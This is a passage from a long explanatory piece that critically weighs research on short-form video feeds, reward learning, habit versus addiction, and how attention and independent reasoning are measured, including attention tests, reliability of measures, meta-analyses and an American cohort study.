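The comparison with slot machines still fails in several ways. A slot machine pays out at random, with the same odds for everyone, whereas a dull clip in a personalised feed is often just a bad prediction. A company that wanted to imitate a slot machine would sometimes hold back a good clip instead of ranking it first. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) concludes that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and that showing they do would require design evidence that companies have not made public. A gambler also loses money on most spins and may continue to win it back, while a viewer loses a few seconds and can skip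 the rest of a boring clip.

Unlike the spins of a slot machine, clips also affect each other. A third bread lesson in a row is duller than the first. If clips were independent, removing some at random would leave the odds unchanged and nobody should notice. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counting How the Seconds Count*. Participants browsed their own TikTok feeds in a web browser for two ten-minute sessions, and in one of them an extension secretly hid some of the videos at random. Among 34 people who lost 30% of their videos, the average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale. Among 21 people who lost 5%, it did not change significantly.

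Masood and colleagues suspect that TikTok spaces out similar videos and that the larger cut disrupted this spacing. The groups were small, and the experiment measured how engaged people felt rather than how long they would have stayed. It also tested the order of the feed, not the effect of unpredictable rewards. But it suggests that a good feed depends partly on how its videos are arranged, which has no counterpart in a slot machine.

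### Why the surprise never ends

A simple rule describes how an animal or a person might learn what to expect:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

V is the reward the user expects from a swipe, and r is the reward the swipe brings. The difference, r − V, is the surprise, which researchers call the reward prediction error. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one result changes the expectation.

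Suppose a quarter of clips give our viewer a reward of 1 (a hit) and the rest give nothing (a miss). With a = 0.1 and V starting at 0, a first hit raises V to 0.1, and a miss then lowers it to 0.09. After many swipes V settles near 0.25, where the rises and falls balance. A hit now gives a surprise of +0.75 and a miss gives −0.25, so the average surprise is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

On a feed where every clip brings a reward of exactly 0.25, V settles at the same value, but the surprises fade. On the unpredictable feed, they continue for as long as the viewer can't tell which clip will be good.

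V, the expected reward, is 0.25 on both feeds, so a viewer who went by expected reward alone would swipe just as much on either. The rule therefore doesn't imply that the unpredictable feed is more compulsive. Fishing is also unpredictable, and most anglers can stop. To explain compulsion we need a further assumption, such as that uncertainty is attractive in itself or that hits make a deeper impression than misses.

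*Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) supports the idea that uncertainty is attractive in itself, partly with animal experiments. In one, animals that had received unpredictable rewards later made riskier choices than animals that had received predictable ones. This result does not show that people are unable to put down their phones.

The idea that hits count for more than misses is easier to test. If our viewer learned twice as fast from hits as from misses, V would settle at 0.4 instead of 0.25, and they would overrate each upcoming swipe. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias in how 2,696 Twitter users responded to likes, and found little evidence of it.

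The rule also fails to match the pigeons' behaviour. If the good clips stop, ten misses reduce V from 0.25 to about 0.09. A viewer who had enjoyed every clip would start at 1 and still be at 0.35 after ten misses, so under the rule this viewer should keep watching for longer. But animals that were rewarded every time give up sooner than those rewarded only some of the time. Their persistence must depend on something the rule leaves out, such as a memory of how long they usually go without a reward.

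### Rewards and habits on real platforms

Much of the research on real platforms looks at posting, which leaves a record of both the behaviour and the reward. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. In their model, people weigh the effort of posting often against the likes they miss by waiting, so they should post sooner when likes are plentiful. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

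These records alone can't show that the likes caused the posting, because someone on a spectacular holiday may post more and also get more likes. So the researchers had 176 people post memes in a 25-minute online session and controlled how many likes each post got. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) describe a similar experiment with 194 people in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*. They found that a drop in likes had no such effect on how quickly adolescents or adults posted, though it lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. They also analysed the Instagram records of 16,613 people and estimated that adolescents' learning rate was 44% higher than adults', but people varied so much within each age group that the two groups overlapped almost completely.

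Both experiments changed the number of likes but not how predictable they were. So they test whether people respond to rewards, as a waiter might work harder for better tips, and not whether unpredictability is habit-forming. They are also weak evidence about our viewer, who posted nothing all evening. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish whether heavy use is addictive.

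Turner and colleagues asked whether habit might explain posting better than rewards do. In their habit model, users keep posting at their recent pace regardless of likes, while in their reward model they post faster when likes increase. A mixture of the two fitted the Twitter data best, and the people who posted most often showed more signs of habit. This fits poorly with the idea that heavy users are the most driven by rewards. But a steady pace can have other causes, such as a job that requires a post every morning.

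The best evidence on time spent comes from a 2020 field experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe in *Digital addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, because cutting their use had made it easier to keep it lower.

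To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Although the limits were optional, 89% of the group used them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they were unhappy with some of the time they spent.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use of the apps, so unlike the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they might not stay away from a feed that leaves them worse off.

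The 31% figure may not apply to today's feeds. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting their limits, and short-form video has grown a great deal since. The experiment also doesn't identify which features caused the problem. People can form habits around a daily crossword, which has no feed or likes, so finding a habit doesn't show that variable rewards produced it.

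### What brain scans show about dopamine

Popular accounts often explain this with dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. Anna Lembke told DW that overstimulation desensitises the brain by making it reduce its dopamine receptors, so people come to need more videos "just to feel normal". Marlene Ebster of the Bayreuth review considered the evidence insufficient for both "extreme dopamine effects" and "brainrot".

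In animals, many dopamine cells become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse, much like r − V in the learning rule. But this kind of signal also accompanies ordinary learning, such as discovering a good restaurant, so its presence would not show that a feed is harmful.

The scans of people watching short videos used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity and doesn't measure dopamine. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes an experiment in which Su, Zhou and colleagues showed 30 TikTok users clips recommended for them and clips recommended for new users. The personalised clips produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a group of regions active when people daydream or think about themselves. They also produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area,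 a small part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine cells.

People presumably found the personalised clips more interesting, and a favourite song might have a similar effect. *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* reports another experiment, in which randomly picked clips activated similar brain regions to clips that TikTok had suggested.

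Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions than such findings support. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'* (2025) uses evidence of activity in the ventral tegmental area to claim that long-term activation there can induce a desire for short videos and problematic use. Su and colleagues compared two kinds of video in the same people, so their study can't show what years of watching would do. To test Lembke's account, researchers would need to measure dopamine receptors before and after months of heavy use and compare the results with those of people who watched less.

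*Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (Setionago, 2026) describes a newer experiment on self-control, in which Hong and colleagues scanned the brains of 56 young adults who were free to skip any video. While participants watched videos that they let run to the end, activity in two regions involved in self-control fell below its baseline. The title's "shuts down" is too strong, because people had less to decide during a video they were content to watch and may have needed less control. The researchers didn't assess compulsive use in detail, so the scans can't show that lower activity makes people unable to stop.

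### Addiction or habit

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in the economist's sense, where using something today makes people use it more tomorrow and they fail to keep to their own plans. Clinicians also look for signs such as tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite harm. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, doesn't list social media addiction. A habit is a response that has been repeated until a familiar cue triggers it with little thought or desire. Someone with a checking habit may unlock their phone at a bus stop without wanting anything from it, and may not miss it when it is in another room.

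In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) tested a theory that addiction increases how much people want something without increasing how much they like it. In their first experiment, 95 people chose whether to make an effort in return for time on TikTok or Netflix. They enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix and were no more willing to work for it. The second experiment involved 235 TikTok users, 122 of whom said they felt addicted to it. The researchers made TikTok less enjoyable by removing colour and sound. If the 122 were addicted in the usual sense, they should have kept working for this version more persistently than the others, but they did not.

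Some of this evidence is weak. The first experiment's data were only about three times as likely if people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally as if they didn't. Netflix is also a demanding comparison, since many people find it hard to stop watching too. In the second experiment, removing the colour and sound greatly reduced enjoyment across all participants but hardly changed their general willingness to make an effort to watch TikTok. People who persist when the reward has lost its appeal may be acting out of habit, whether or not they feel addicted.

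Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most heavy Instagram users have a habit and mistake it for an addiction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025) summarises their research. In a survey of 380 American adults, 18% believed they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% met the criteria. Anderson and Wood then ran an experiment with 824 people. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use, and felt less in control and more guilty than a group that went straight to the questions. Calling a habit an addiction may therefore discourage people from trying to change it, though people who feel less in control for a few minutes may still be just as able to stop.

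Many of the other 98% may still spend more time on the app than they would like, as Allcott and colleagues' participants did. We can't learn much about teenagers from the survey, since the average age was 44. Esther Rincón, a psychologist who commented on the research for Science Media Centre Spain, says clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school.

Either habit or addiction would explain why people check their phones so often, but frequent checking is not evidence of weaker attention. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who cut their phone use reported better concentration and less distraction. This could be because they were interrupted less often, even if their ability to concentrate had not changed.

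## How attention and independent reasoning are measured

Tests can help distinguish a better ability to concentrate from fewer interruptions, because everyone does the same task under similar conditions. But each test covers only a small part of attention, and scores also depend on how hard people try.

### Press for every digit except 3

In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), digits appear one at a time and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Threes are rare, so pressing soon becomes automatic, and someone whose mind has wandered tends to press for the 3 as well. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave a ten-minute version to 310 students online. Each digit appeared for a quarter of a second, and 15 of the digits were threes. From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy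 fell by about 7% and the students' ratings of their own mind wandering rose by 26%.

Researchers often combine the two kinds of mistake, missing an ordinary digit and pressing for a 3, in a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The score d′ is z(hits) − z(false alarms). Hits are the share of digits other than three for which the participant pressed the key, and false alarms are the share of threes for which they pressed it. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.645. Someone with 95% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of 1.645 − (−0.524), or about 2.17. With 20% false alarms, their d′ would be 1.645 − (−0.842), or about 2.49. Someone who presses at random has equal hits and false alarms, so their d′ is zero.

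A participant who becomes more reluctant to press will make fewer false alarms, which can look like better attention, but will also miss more ordinary digits. The formula accounts for both changes. With 90% hits and 19% false alarms, d′ is 2.16, almost the same as with 95% hits and 30% false alarms.

Participants who wait a little longer before each press have more time to hold back, so they can raise their d′ without paying more attention. People wrongly press for 30% to 50% of the threes, and those who respond faster make more of these errors, according to *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*. Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, consider the usual error scores a problematic measure of inattention for this reason, and propose statistical corrections.

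Chance also affects the score when there are so few threes. With 15 of them, the difference between 20% and 30% false alarms is only one or two key presses. Someone whose long-run rate is 30% has about a one in four chance of making either at most two false alarms or at least seven in a single sitting.

The SART also can't easily distinguish people who are unable to concentrate from people who don't care to. In Schwartzman and colleagues' study, more motivated students showed a smaller rise in mind wandering, and their response times stayed steadier. If heavy users of video feeds find the task especially dull, they may do badly on it even though their ability to concentrate is intact.

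### Fading scenes, arrows and coloured words

The gradual-onset continuous performance task follows the same rule but uses photographs, each fading into the next over 0.8 seconds. The participant presses a key for city scenes, which make up 90% of the images, and does not press it for mountains. The images fade because a sudden change would itself attract attention, as *Gender Differences in Sustained Attentional Control Relate to Gender Inequality across Countries* explains. People can take the test at home, and their scores correlate with the attention problems they report in everyday life, according to *Childhood Adversity and Dimensional Variations in Adult Sustained Attention*.

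The test shows three hundred images in four minutes, so it is weak evidence of whether someone could follow a difficult book for an hour. Scores also depend on motivation. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the prospect of money can reduce the usual decline in performance during the task, so someone who does badly without payment may still have the ability to do well.

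In the Attention Network Test, the participant sees a row of arrows and reports which way the middle one points. Sometimes a signal warns that the row is about to appear or shows where it will appear, and sometimes the outer arrows point the opposite way from the middle one. The test measures how much a warning speeds the participant up, how much knowing the location helps, and how much the conflicting arrows slow them down. *Effects of motor imagery based brain-computer interface on upper limb function*, a trial with stroke patients, describes these three scores as alertness, orientation and executive control.

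These scores are differences between response times, which makes them hard to interpret. If someone takes 560 milliseconds to respond without a warning and 520 with one, their alerting score is 40. Someone who takes 520 either way scores zero, perhaps because they were fully alert all along. PsyPost's *Active short video use linked to altered attention and brain connectivity* reports that people who often liked and commented on short videos benefited less from the warning, and presents this as a sign of lower readiness to respond. That interpretation would be more convincing if these people were also slower after the warning.

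In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. This is harder when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and the score is the extra time or errors that the conflict causes. Each answer takes about a second, so the test can't show whether someone's attention lasts. Psychologists often use it to measure inhibitory control, but *On the reliability of behavioral measures of cognitive control* notes that some doubt it measures inhibition at all.

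In the Schulte grid test, participants find the numbers 1 to 25 in order on a jumbled five-by-five grid as fast as possible. An average adult needs about 20 seconds, according to *Construction of a Three‐Dimensional Preventive Intervention Model for Nurses' Job Burnout*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of physical games on memory and attention in children*, warn that the time reflects visual search, familiarity with numbers and general speed, and shouldn't be read as a direct measure of attentional capacity. Some people also use the grid as a training exercise, and a better time on a second attempt may only mean that the participant has become better at Schulte grids through practice.

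### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

To find out whether heavy users have weaker attention, survey researchers have to rank people by ability. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students twice, three weeks apart, to see whether well-known tests rank people consistently. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. Reliability was 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups for the slowing on the Stroop task, and 0.40 and 0.57 for a test with conflicting arrows. It was higher, at 0.76, for errors on a task where people had to withhold a key press.

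The Stroop effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount. This leaves little difference between people to measure, so small day-to-day fluctuations can change how they rank. An experiment that compares the averages of two groups is less affected, because many of the fluctuations cancel out.

Unreliable scores shrink correlations:

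observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Random measurement error tends to make observed correlations weaker than the true ones. If the true correlation between short-form video use and sustained attention is −0.30, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about −0.30 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or −0.19. Researchers need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30, but more than 200 for one of −0.19. A small survey that finds no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that video use and attention are unrelated.

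Low reliability also limits how strongly different tests can correlate. In Hedge and colleagues' data, slowing on the Stroop task correlated at only 0.14 with slowing on the arrow test, although researchers use both to measure inhibitory control. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation to 0.25, so random error explains only part of the disagreement. The two tests probably measure largely different things, and a deficit on one doesn't establish a general loss of inhibitory control.

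*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tests that gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. Reliability can look high because of how researchers calculate it. *On the reliability of behavioral measures of cognitive control* cites figures of 0.80 to 0.90 for the Stroop task, but these come from comparing two halves of the same test. Someone who slept badly may do equally badly in both halves and recover by the following week, so a study of lasting loss needs scores that are stable over weeks.

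### Recall, logs and addiction scales

Researchers also have to measure how much people use a feed, and the easiest way is to ask them. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use and found an average correlation of 0.38. Reported use was within 5% of logged use in only three of 49 comparisons of average use, and overestimates were as common as underestimates. If these errors were random, a true correlation of −0.30 between logged use and attention would appear as about −0.11 in a study that relied on self-reports.

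Phone logs are better but still incomplete. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, research assistants helped participants take screenshots of the iPhone's Screen Time page, which showed their use over the previous seven days. The page may record an hour on Instagram but not whether the person watched Reels or wrote to their sister. It also misses anything they watched on a television.

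On addiction scales, people answer questions about their relationship with the product, typically whether they have tried to cut down and failed, whether they feel restless without it and whether they keep using it despite harm. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between problematic-use scores and logged use, so a high score does not reliably show how much time someone spends on the product.

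Scales that measure addiction to short-form video partly measure the outcome that researchers want to predict. They include questions about failing to hold back, so they would pick out impulsive people even if the videos had done nothing to them. A link between high scores and weak inhibitory control is therefore close to guaranteed. esanum's *TikTok and Co*, a report on a meta-analysis of short-form video, says the associations with cognition and mental health were strongest where researchers had measured use with addiction scales.

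Questionnaire answers about scrolling and concentration can be correlated even if scrolling and concentration themselves are unrelated. People who judge themselves harshly may report both too much scrolling and poor concentration. If self-criticism has a correlation of 0.4 with each of these reports, it can produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between them.

*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports of their screen use with tracking data from their phones. Scores for social media addiction were more strongly related to reported social media use (standardised coefficient 0.15) than to tracked use (0.06). We would expect this if a shared tendency affected the adolescents' answers about both use and addiction. It could also happen if they remembered use that the tracking missed, though they reported that 94% of their social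 media use was on smartphones.

In *Use it or Lose it*, Drüppel, Dombrowski and Trepte measured short-form video use and sustained attention both objectively and subjectively in 385 people. They measured attention with a response task and self-assessments. In three of the four pairings of a use measure with an attention measure, greater use was significantly associated with attention deficits.

Only one of the four pairings relies on self-report for both use and attention, so at least two of the significant results can't be due to that alone, and at least one of those must involve the response task. This makes the finding more credible than one from a single questionnaire. But with 385 people, a simple correlation of about 0.10 would be significant while explaining just 1% of the differences in people's attention. The results also don't show whether the videos weakened attention or people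 with weaker attention watched more of them.

### Forty-seven seconds on a screen

Journalists often cite figures from Gloria Mark, who studies how people use computers at work, to support the claim that attention spans are shrinking. Mark told Cara Capuano in an interview that the average time people spent on a screen before switching fell from two and a half minutes in 2003 to 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in more recent research. Other teams found averages of 44 and 50 seconds. Half of all stays last 40 seconds or less, and *The average attention span has shrunk to roughly 40 seconds* (Traverso, 2026) uses this lower figure.

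The figures measure how often people switch, not how long they could concentrate if they wanted to. Someone who moves between a document and a spreadsheet every 40 seconds may be working on one report all morning. An average can also hide long periods of concentration. If someone reads for 20 minutes without a break and later looks at messages and other windows 43 times for 20 seconds each, the average time before switching is about 47 seconds.

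The method of measurement also changed. In the early research, observers followed office workers around, while in recent years software has monitored their computers. Software can catch quick switches that an observer would miss, so some of the fall may come from better recording. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, since people now have many more things on their computers to switch to.

Mark thinks frequent switching takes extra effort, because people have to remind themselves each time what they were doing. But according to Traverso, Mark cautions that the measure doesn't capture how long people can focus under ideal conditions, and that the shorter times don't reflect a permanent loss of that ability.

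### Testing whether people think for themselves

Attention scores can't replace a test of reasoning. Hughes, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Brief Mindfulness Practice on Sustained Attention, Attentional Inhibition and Convergent Thinking*, assigned 117 people to a short mindfulness exercise or a control task. The mindfulness group responded faster on the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), reported less mind wandering and did better on a test with conflicting arrows. But they solved no more rebus puzzles than the control group. In these puzzles, people work out a familiar phrase from an arrangement of words and pictures, which tests only one kind of reasoning. The faster SART responses are also ambiguous, because people who respond faster on that task often make more errors.

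No single measure of independent reasoning is enough, as the example of the person who let a chatbot decide about the £35 train card shows. The most direct measure is unaided performance. Researchers could let people use a chatbot for some discount problems, then take it away and score their answers to new ones. This would show whether the buyer could still work out a third of £120, but not whether they would bother to when a chatbot was available. A low score in the first few minutes might also reflect annoyance at losing the tool.

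Counting skipped questions separately from wrong answers helps because two people may get 60% of the problems right, one having made mistakes on the rest and the other having never tried them. Someone who skips a lot may have become less persistent, or may have reasonably decided that a tedious sum with no reward wasn't worth doing. Researchers can check which explanation is right by paying for correct answers.

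Software can also record whether people open the sources a chatbot cites. More clicks don't necessarily mean better judgement, since a person may already know an answer is right, or may open a source without reading it. A stronger test mixes correct answers with planted mistakes, such as advice that ignores the card's rush-hour restriction. The formula for d′ also works here, with accepted correct answers as hits and accepted wrong ones as false alarms. Someone who accepts 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones scores 2.17. Someone who distrusts everything will reject more mistakes but also more good advice, so they won't necessarily score higher.

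Reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In a question of this style, a ticket and a coffee cost £11 together, and the ticket costs £10 more than the coffee. Many people first think the coffee costs £1, but then the ticket would cost £11 on its own. The correct answer is 50p. Such questions test whether people check an answer that comes easily. They also depend on skill with numbers, and they stop working once people have seen them.

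Self-reports are useful for learning what people experience, such as whether a decision felt like their own, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people reason. People misjudge how long they spend on their phones, and the quality of their thinking is harder to observe. Our buyer might sincerely say they had considered the card carefully because they read the chatbot's answer before paying.

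Researchers can use electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp while someone works. If activity associated with effort falls when people use a chatbot, they may be doing less of the work themselves, but this doesn't mean they have become less able to do it. Tech Labari's *New Research Study Says Your Social Media Habit Might Be Ruining Your Ability To Focus* covers an EEG study in which people with high and low addiction scores showed different brain activity but no significant difference in speed or accuracy. According to the article, EEG detected what a standard test would have missed. But the difference in brain activity might equally have no effect on what people can do, and researchers could only settle this by measuring later performance.

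### Separating a lasting loss from an after-effect

A single test can't show how long a deficit lasts. Someone who takes the Sustained Attention to Response Task just after an hour of scrolling may do poorly because they are tired or still thinking about the videos. To distinguish these temporary effects from a lasting loss, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use the feed or not, then test the same people several times.

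Suppose volunteers who rarely watch short-form video agree to use a feed for an hour a day, or to watch an hour of longer programmes instead, for three months. Everyone takes the test before the experiment and again at the end of the three months, once straight after watching and once the next morning before they have watched anything. Then nobody uses the feed for a month, and they all take the test once more. These made-up d′ scores show what the researchers might find:

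| Time of test | Longer programmes | Feed, if there is only an after-effect | Feed, if there is a lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Three months later, straight after watching | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The next morning | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| After a month without the feed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The last test is necessary because a low score the next morning could mean that people were restless without their feed or had slept badly after watching late. If the score recovered within the month, the feed's effect would have lasted longer than an evening but not been permanent.

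Participants usually improve with practice, so the researchers should compare the groups' scores at each test, not look at whether one group's scores rose or fell. They should also pay participants for accuracy in some sessions. If the gap between the groups disappears in those sessions, the feed has probably made people less willing to concentrate, not less able. The researchers also need to log use and track dropouts, because people who find it hardest to give up the feed may be more likely to leave before the final test.

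The same timetable would work for comparing a chatbot tuned for engagement with a version that is not, using unaided problems and planted mistakes instead of the SART.

Three months may be too short if the harm takes years to build up, and few people would let a researcher choose their apps for that long. Researchers can instead follow people for years without controlling which apps they use. *Longitudinal Study on Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART)* used data from a survey that gave the SART to the same people four years apart. Adding logs of feed use to such a survey would show whether attention declined more among heavy users, but those users might also differ in sleep, work or health. Researchers could then ask some of the heavy users, chosen at random, to stop for several months. If their scores rose above those of the people who carried on, at least part of the deficit was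 reversible. If they didn't, the researchers still couldn't tell whether the feed had caused a lasting loss or these people had always found it hard to concentrate.

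## Short videos and attention in surveys and cohort studies

Most research on short-form video uses a much weaker design than that, usually questioning or testing a group of people once to see whether those who watch more also concentrate less well. In *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), Lan Nguyen, Jared Walters and colleagues combined the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer cognition, with an average correlation of −0.34. The correlations were strongest for attention (−0.38) and inhibitory control (−0.41), and the pattern was similar in young people and adults.

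### What a correlation of −0.38 means

In a group of 200 people, a correlation of −0.38 between short-video viewing and attention would mean that about 62 of the 100 who watch the most are in the less attentive half of the group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If viewing and attention were unrelated, the number would be about 50. The correlation does not mean that viewers lose 38% of their attention.

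The square of the correlation is 0.14, so viewing alone predicts about 14% of the variation in people's attention. This would be a serious effect if the videos caused all of it, but the correlation would be the same if people with poor attention watched more.

### Fourteen studies, mostly of compulsive viewing

Only 14 of the 71 studies measured cognition, and most of the rest dealt with mental health alone. In *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, Brown (2025) says that all 14 took place in China and nearly all concerned problematic or compulsive viewing. But many people took the result as a finding about nearly 100,000 viewers. Brown quotes the psychologist Adam Grant, who cited all 71 studies and more than 98,000 people as evidence of the link with attention and self-control. Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of social media, wrote of "the global destruction of the human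 ability to pay attention".

The correlation with cognition also depended heavily on how researchers measured viewing. Brown reports correlations of −0.20 for viewing time, −0.37 for addiction scales and −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps. Addiction scales include questions about self-control, so some link is to be expected. Brown argues that if watching videos damaged people's minds, viewing time would show a stronger correlation, and that people with poor self-control are simply more likely to become compulsive viewers.

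This is a good reason not to treat −0.38 as the effect of hours spent watching, but it doesn't show that long viewing is harmless. People report their viewing time so inaccurately that its true correlation with attention could be much stronger than −0.20. Even at −0.20, about 56 of the 100 heavy viewers in our example would be in the less attentive half.

Nguyen and colleagues found only weak links between short-video use and language or memory, and no link with reasoning. Few studies tested reasoning, so a real link could have gone undetected. Fewer than half of the 71 studies adjusted for other factors, usually age and gender. Only about a tenth adjusted for general social media use, so the correlations may partly reflect time spent on social media in general.

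Nguyen and colleagues urge caution because most of the studies measured viewing and health or cognition at the same time. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* that they accept that people who already have attention problems may be more likely to overuse the apps. They also suggest that the videos could do harm by getting people used to fast, exciting clips, which may make slower tasks such as reading harder to stick with. A one-off survey can't test this claim because it is about change over time. One team they cite found the usual correlation with sustained attention in a survey, but no significant change in a longer experiment.

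### Two later reviews

*Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning in adolescents and youth* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of people aged 11 to 31. Twenty of the studies came from China, and 21 measured participants only once. Only three reported confounding variables, which are other factors that could explain a link. The correlations between addiction scores and aspects of attention ranged from about −0.21 to −0.60.

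In their review, Mona and colleagues conclude that short-video addiction undermines attention and self-control, but they also describe self-control as protection against addiction. All seven of the self-control studies they reviewed treated it as a predictor of addictive use. In one, teenagers who exercised more had better self-control and, apparently for that reason, lower addiction scores. Self-control and addiction would be negatively correlated whether addiction weakens self-control or poor self-control leads to addiction, so the review gives little reason to prefer the first explanation, which is the one in its title.

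The University of Bayreuth review that DW covered, *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), has similar problems. It found 42 studies of people aged 25 or under, none of which used phone logs or other objective records of viewing. The studies used 15 questionnaires to measure problematic use, and their thresholds for excessive viewing ranged from two to seven hours a day. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. The few studies that followed people over time dealt with body image, depression and addiction, not attention. More surveys of this kind could measure the correlation more precisely, but they wouldn't explain it.

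### Memory and vocabulary in an American cohort

A cohort study follows the same people for years, so researchers can at least see whether heavy use came before poor scores. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study began in 2016 and recruited 11,962 American children, most aged 9 or 10. Several teams have used its data to study social media.

In a 2025 letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jason Nagata and colleagues sorted 6,554 of these children into three groups by how their social media use changed over two years. According to Michigan Public (2025), 58% used little or no social media throughout, 37% rose to about an hour a day by age 13, and 6% reached three hours or more. The researchers adjusted for family income, parents' education and mental health symptoms.

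The heaviest social media users scored 1.68 points lower than the lightest on reading words aloud, 3.85 lower on vocabulary and 4.51 lower on remembering a sequence of pictures, according to HealthDay's *Increasing social media use in early teen years tied to cognitive performance* (2025). The middle group was 1.4 to 2.1 points behind on the same tests. These tests usually have a standard deviation of 15, so the gaps range from about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. All three groups had average scores in the normal range.

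The letter by Nagata's team gives little support to the claim that social media weakens attention. Petrova (2025), in *Higher social media engagement linked to reduced performance on cognitive assessments*, reports no significant deficit on the Flanker test, which uses conflicting arrows to measure attention and inhibitory control. Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis found that these two abilities had the strongest links to short-form video. The results may differ because Nagata's team studied ordinary children and social media in general, while most of the studies in the meta-analysis looked at compulsive viewing of short videos. Petrova also notes that children who struggle at school may turn to social media as a distraction, so the letter doesn't show whether the difficulties or the social media use came first.

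Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps, because similar ones appeared on several tests and a second analysis of the cohort also found gaps clearly different from zero. The psychologist Chris Ferguson disagrees in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research letter on social media use trajectories* (2025), saying the effects are so small that they are probably statistical noise. Bias is a greater worry than chance, because with thousands of participants, even a slight difference between the families in each group can produce a statistically significant result.

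The second analysis, *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026), covers 7,528 children and has stronger controls. The children heard a list of 15 words five times and recalled as many as they could after each reading, so the maximum score was 75. Besides family background, the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression and ADHD, other screen time, and the child's score on the same test two years earlier.

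| Pattern of social media use | Share of children | Hours a day by age 13 | Adjusted difference in words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very low | 54.7% | 0.1 | (comparison group) |
| Low but increasing | 38.8% | 0.8 | −1.38 |
| High and increasing | 6.4% | 3.1 | −1.90 |

The average score was 44.2 words with a standard deviation of 9.1, so the heaviest users were about 0.2 standard deviations behind. Nagata and colleagues describe the effects as small.

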